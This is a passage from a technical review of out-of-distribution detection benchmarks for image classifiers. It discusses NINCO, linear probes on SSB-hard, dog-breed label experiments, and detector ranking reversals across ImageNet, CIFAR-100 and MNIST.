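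Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", to avoid this. They chose classes that do not overlap with ImageNet's, inspected every image themselves and removed any that showed, or might have shown, an ImageNet object. That left 5,879 images.

Some of the remaining classes were very difficult. The Mahalanobis detector on a pretrained vision transformer had the best average of all the combinations tested, yet it accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the network tended to classify as sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which the network confused with bagels.

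Simple synthetic tests on far-away inputs revealed failures that NINCO's closer inputs did not. A variant of the Mahalanobis detector was among the best on NINCO for most networks, but was one of the detectors that often failed the synthetic tests.

### Information the detectors do not use

Low scores on a close set have two possible causes: the network's features may not contain the difference, or the detector may not use it. Long and colleagues built their linear probe to distinguish these cases. The procedure is:

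1. Freeze the trained classifier and compute features for both groups of images.
2. Train a linear classifier on half of the OOD images and an equal number of ImageNet images, with labels that mark which is which.
3. Measure the AUROC with which it separates the two groups.

Long and colleagues chose a linear probe because the classifier's last layer is also linear. On SSB-hard, the probe scored 96.8% and the best detector 77.2%. They conclude that detectors fail to use a difference present in the features, and that SSB-hard is therefore a worthwhile research problem.

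The mislabelled images weaken this conclusion. If 41.6% of the OOD images scored like average ImageNet images and a detector separated all the others perfectly, its AUROC would be 1 − 0.416/2, or 79.2%. That is only two points above the best detector's AUROC.

To reach 96.8%, the probe must also rank the mislabelled images correctly in at least 92% of comparisons. It can do so by learning from the labelled examples what rainbow lorikeets look like. A detector that accepts these images as lorikeets is not making a mistake, so part of the 19.6-point gap is not a fault.

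The 8.4-point gap on NINCO is better evidence of unused information, because the dataset's makers removed such images. Some of that gap may still come from differences in source, since most NINCO images are not from ImageNet. The probe even scored 66.5% on ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs of the same 1,000 classes.

The probe also has an advantage that no detector has in use, because it is built with knowledge of which unknown classes will appear. Its score shows what someone with that knowledge could extract from the features, and a detector built without it may never come close to that score.

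### When the network had no reason to learn the difference

A close test can also be hard because training never required the network to learn the relevant difference. Long and colleagues demonstrated this with 100 of ImageNet's dog breeds. They trained some ResNet-50 networks to classify the breeds as 100 separate classes, and others to classify them all as a single class, "dog", alongside 99 non-dog classes. They then tested both groups on 26 new breeds.

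| Detector | Breeds merged | Breeds separate |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| ODIN | 52.6% | 75.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 50.3% | 75.4% |
| DICE | 51.0% | 71.5% |
| GradNorm | 50.1% | 58.9% |

With merged breeds, all 15 detectors scored between 50% and 53%, about the same as guessing. With separate breeds, most scored between about 70% and 76%. The training labels affected the scores far more than the choice of detector did. A network trained to treat all dogs alike is behaving correctly when it treats a new breed as a dog, so the merged-breed scores alone are not enough to conclude that the detectors are bad.

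To explain this, Long and colleagues define the "semantic difference space". In the simplest version, each class k has a centre μₖ, and the space consists of all directions that can be made by combining the differences between centres:

S = span(μ₁ − μ₂, μ₂ − μ₃, …)

A direction outside this space does not help tell the training classes apart. Under their assumptions, training drives the classifier's weights in such directions to zero, so changes along them no longer affect its output.

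Their synthetic experiment makes this concrete. Each input consists of four numbers, and the four training classes have these centres:

- (2, 2, 2, 2)
- (2, −2, 2, 2)
- (−2, 2, 2, 2)
- (−2, −2, 2, 2)

Only the first two numbers differ between classes, so the classifier learns to ignore the other two. The researchers then compared inputs from the first class with inputs from new classes.

| Centre of the new class | Distance from the first class | AUROC, maximum softmax |
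|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 2, 2) | 2.0 | 78.4% |
| (2, 2, −2, −2) | 5.7 | 50.5% |

The farther new class was almost three times as far away as the closer one, but it could not be detected from the classifier's output because it differed only in the numbers that the classifier does not use. The closer class lay halfway between two training classes, where the classifier has low confidence. Measuring distances between the raw inputs would have easily revealed the farther class, so the limit applies only to detectors that rely on what the classifier retains.

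The same reasoning helps explain why far-away inputs are often easy to detect. Networks trained only on dog breeds detected non-dog images with AUROCs between 93% and 98%. According to Long and colleagues, such images contain no information about breeds, so they do not produce the strong evidence for one breed that a dog image does.

The breed experiment is convincing without the theory, which is less reliable for real networks. The theory's linear version assumes Gaussian classes, and its general version assumes that the inputs vary independently and that the training loss approaches zero. It predicts that a network trained to recognise objects will ignore changes of style, but one such network detected an unfamiliar style, quick line drawings, with an AUROC of up to 94%. Long and colleagues suggest that training can introduce unintended factors into the space. That may be right, but if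 we count any difference a network detects as part of the space after the fact, the theory cannot predict which tests are fair.

### Rankings that do not transfer

Even a fair close test may not predict which detector will do best elsewhere. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, compared detectors on 16 pairs of photograph datasets, without tuning on OOD images. No detector beat any other on all 16. The Mahalanobis detector beat ODIN on 12 pairs, but on only three when the researchers used 10% of the training images.

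"No true state of the art" slightly overstates this result. With all the training data, both ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector beat the plain softmax score on 14 of the 16 pairs. A tester choosing without further information would have had good reason to avoid the softmax score.

Tajwar and colleagues also constructed two examples in the plane to show that reversals need not come from faulty experiments:

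- The OOD points lie far from the training data and far from the boundary between the two classes. A linear classifier is more confident about them than about any familiar point, so the softmax score has an AUROC of 0%. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest training point scores 100%.
- The OOD points lie close to the boundary, and a few unusual training points lie close to them. The softmax score reaches 100%, while the distance detector scores only 32.5%.

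Noise that is much brighter than any digit can resemble the first case, and a character halfway between two digits can resemble the second.

*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, July 2026) reports a larger comparison that includes MNIST. The comparison uses CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. CLIP can classify digits without further training by comparing an image with a short description of each class. Each of the seven detectors had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one of the 17 in-distribution datasets.

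The table gives the FPR95 for five detectors from the main experiments. MCM is the maximum softmax probability applied to CLIP's matching scores. NegLabel also compares the image with thousands of words that do not describe any known class.

| Detector | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 46.2% | 88.7% | 69.0% |
| LogitGap | 59.1% | 88.0% | 50.7% |
| MCM | 60.0% | 82.4% | 30.8% |
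| Maximum logit | 72.7% | 61.5% | 23.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 96.6% | 37.7% | 0.2% |

These five detectors rank in exactly the reverse order on MNIST and ImageNet, although some of the other detectors tested do not fit the pattern. De la Jara and colleagues explain many of the reversals by the level of the logits, which is the value of the top logit, and their sharpness, which is how far the top logit exceeds the average. The softmax function discards the level, whereas the maximum logit keeps it. The dataset determines which of these two properties separates familiar from unfamiliar images.

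LogitGap is an instructive case. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, presented it as consistently better than earlier scores, with tests on NINCO, ImageNet-OOD and other close sets. It averages the gap between the top logit and the other logits:

S(x) = [(z₁ − z₂) + (z₁ − z₃) + … + (z₁ − z_N)] / (N − 1)

where z₁ is the largest logit, z₂ the second largest, and so on. The designers recommend leaving out the smallest logits, because most of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are irrelevant to any given image.

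If N covers all classes, this score ranks images exactly as the sharpness does, and De la Jara and colleagues found almost identical results for MCM and the sharpness. The difference between 30.8% and 50.7% on MNIST must therefore come mainly from leaving out logits. With only ten classes, the low logits may help show what the image is not. This would have been hard to see in the tests on NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, because they involved at least 100 known classes.

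However, the MNIST results are weak evidence about ordinary digit classifiers, because CLIP labelled only 38% of the digits correctly. The Mahalanobis detector also had an advantage on MNIST, since it learned from 1,000 unlabelled digits and could recognise their uniform appearance.

### The objection that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues would not expect closer tests to lead to a solution, because they hold that a classifier's outputs and features measure something other than whether an input comes from a different source. Like Long and colleagues, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on labelled features from both groups. But they conclude nearly the opposite, that no detector based on those features can avoid the errors the oracle makes. On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle's error was still above 5% for the largest network they tested, which was trained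 on images from across the internet.

The rest of the error comes largely from irrelevant features. Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions that worked best for a given OOD set, which improved the Mahalanobis detector by more than ten points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Choosing the right features would therefore require knowing in advance which OOD inputs the detector will face.

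An extra class for unknown inputs has a similar limit. In one experiment, a network was trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It then classified bottles and cans as unfamiliar, because they resemble cups, but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice.

Other results support a less pessimistic view. In *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024), the nearest-neighbour detector usually did better with features from a network trained with class labels than with features learned without them. In the breed experiment, finer labels also made new breeds detectable. Training a classifier can therefore produce features that are useful for detection, even though it isn't trained for that task.

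Users also do not always need to know whether an image comes from a different source. A form reader that rejects a genuine digit halfway between 4 and 9 makes an error by this standard, but the rejection is right for the person who would otherwise have to correct the database. Li and colleagues themselves recommend first deciding whether a system should reject unfamiliar images or handle them well, for example when a system trained on handwritten digits is given typed ones.

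Their objection shows that a good result on one OOD set is weak evidence about another, however close the first set is to the training data. The scores may still be useful when the tester can say which unknown inputs to expect.

### What carries over to digits

The Gram-matrix detector's results in OpenOOD show that reversals between test sets also occur with ordinary MNIST classifiers. Wrong labels are also a problem here, since some letters and Omniglot characters look like digits.

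Saturation is worse for digits than for ImageNet, and it affects close tests too. The best AUROC on held-out digits is already close to 100%, so using them instead of noise leaves little room for improvement on that metric. FPR95 still separates the detectors, so the argument for closer digit tests depends more on errors at a usable threshold than on AUROC.

The results on merged breeds, the gap between detectors and linear probes on SSB-hard, and the vanishing gains on ImageNet-OOD come only from photographs. High scores on held-out digits suggest that a network trained on some digits usually learns the features needed to detect others. This may not hold for every letter. A Q can look like a 0 with a short tail, and a network may learn to ignore the tail if it never needs one to tell digits apart. It could also learn to ignore the crossbar on a 7, but that would be correct because a 7 with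 a crossbar is still a 7.

After a low score on Q, a tester should first look at the images, because some people's Qs may have no visible tail. The tester can then train a linear probe on the network's features for half of the Qs and an equal number of 0s, and test it on the rest. If the probe fails, a different score computed from the same features is unlikely to help, and the developer would need to change the training, for instance by adding letters as classes. If the probe succeeds, the features contain the difference between Q and 0, and another detector might find it.
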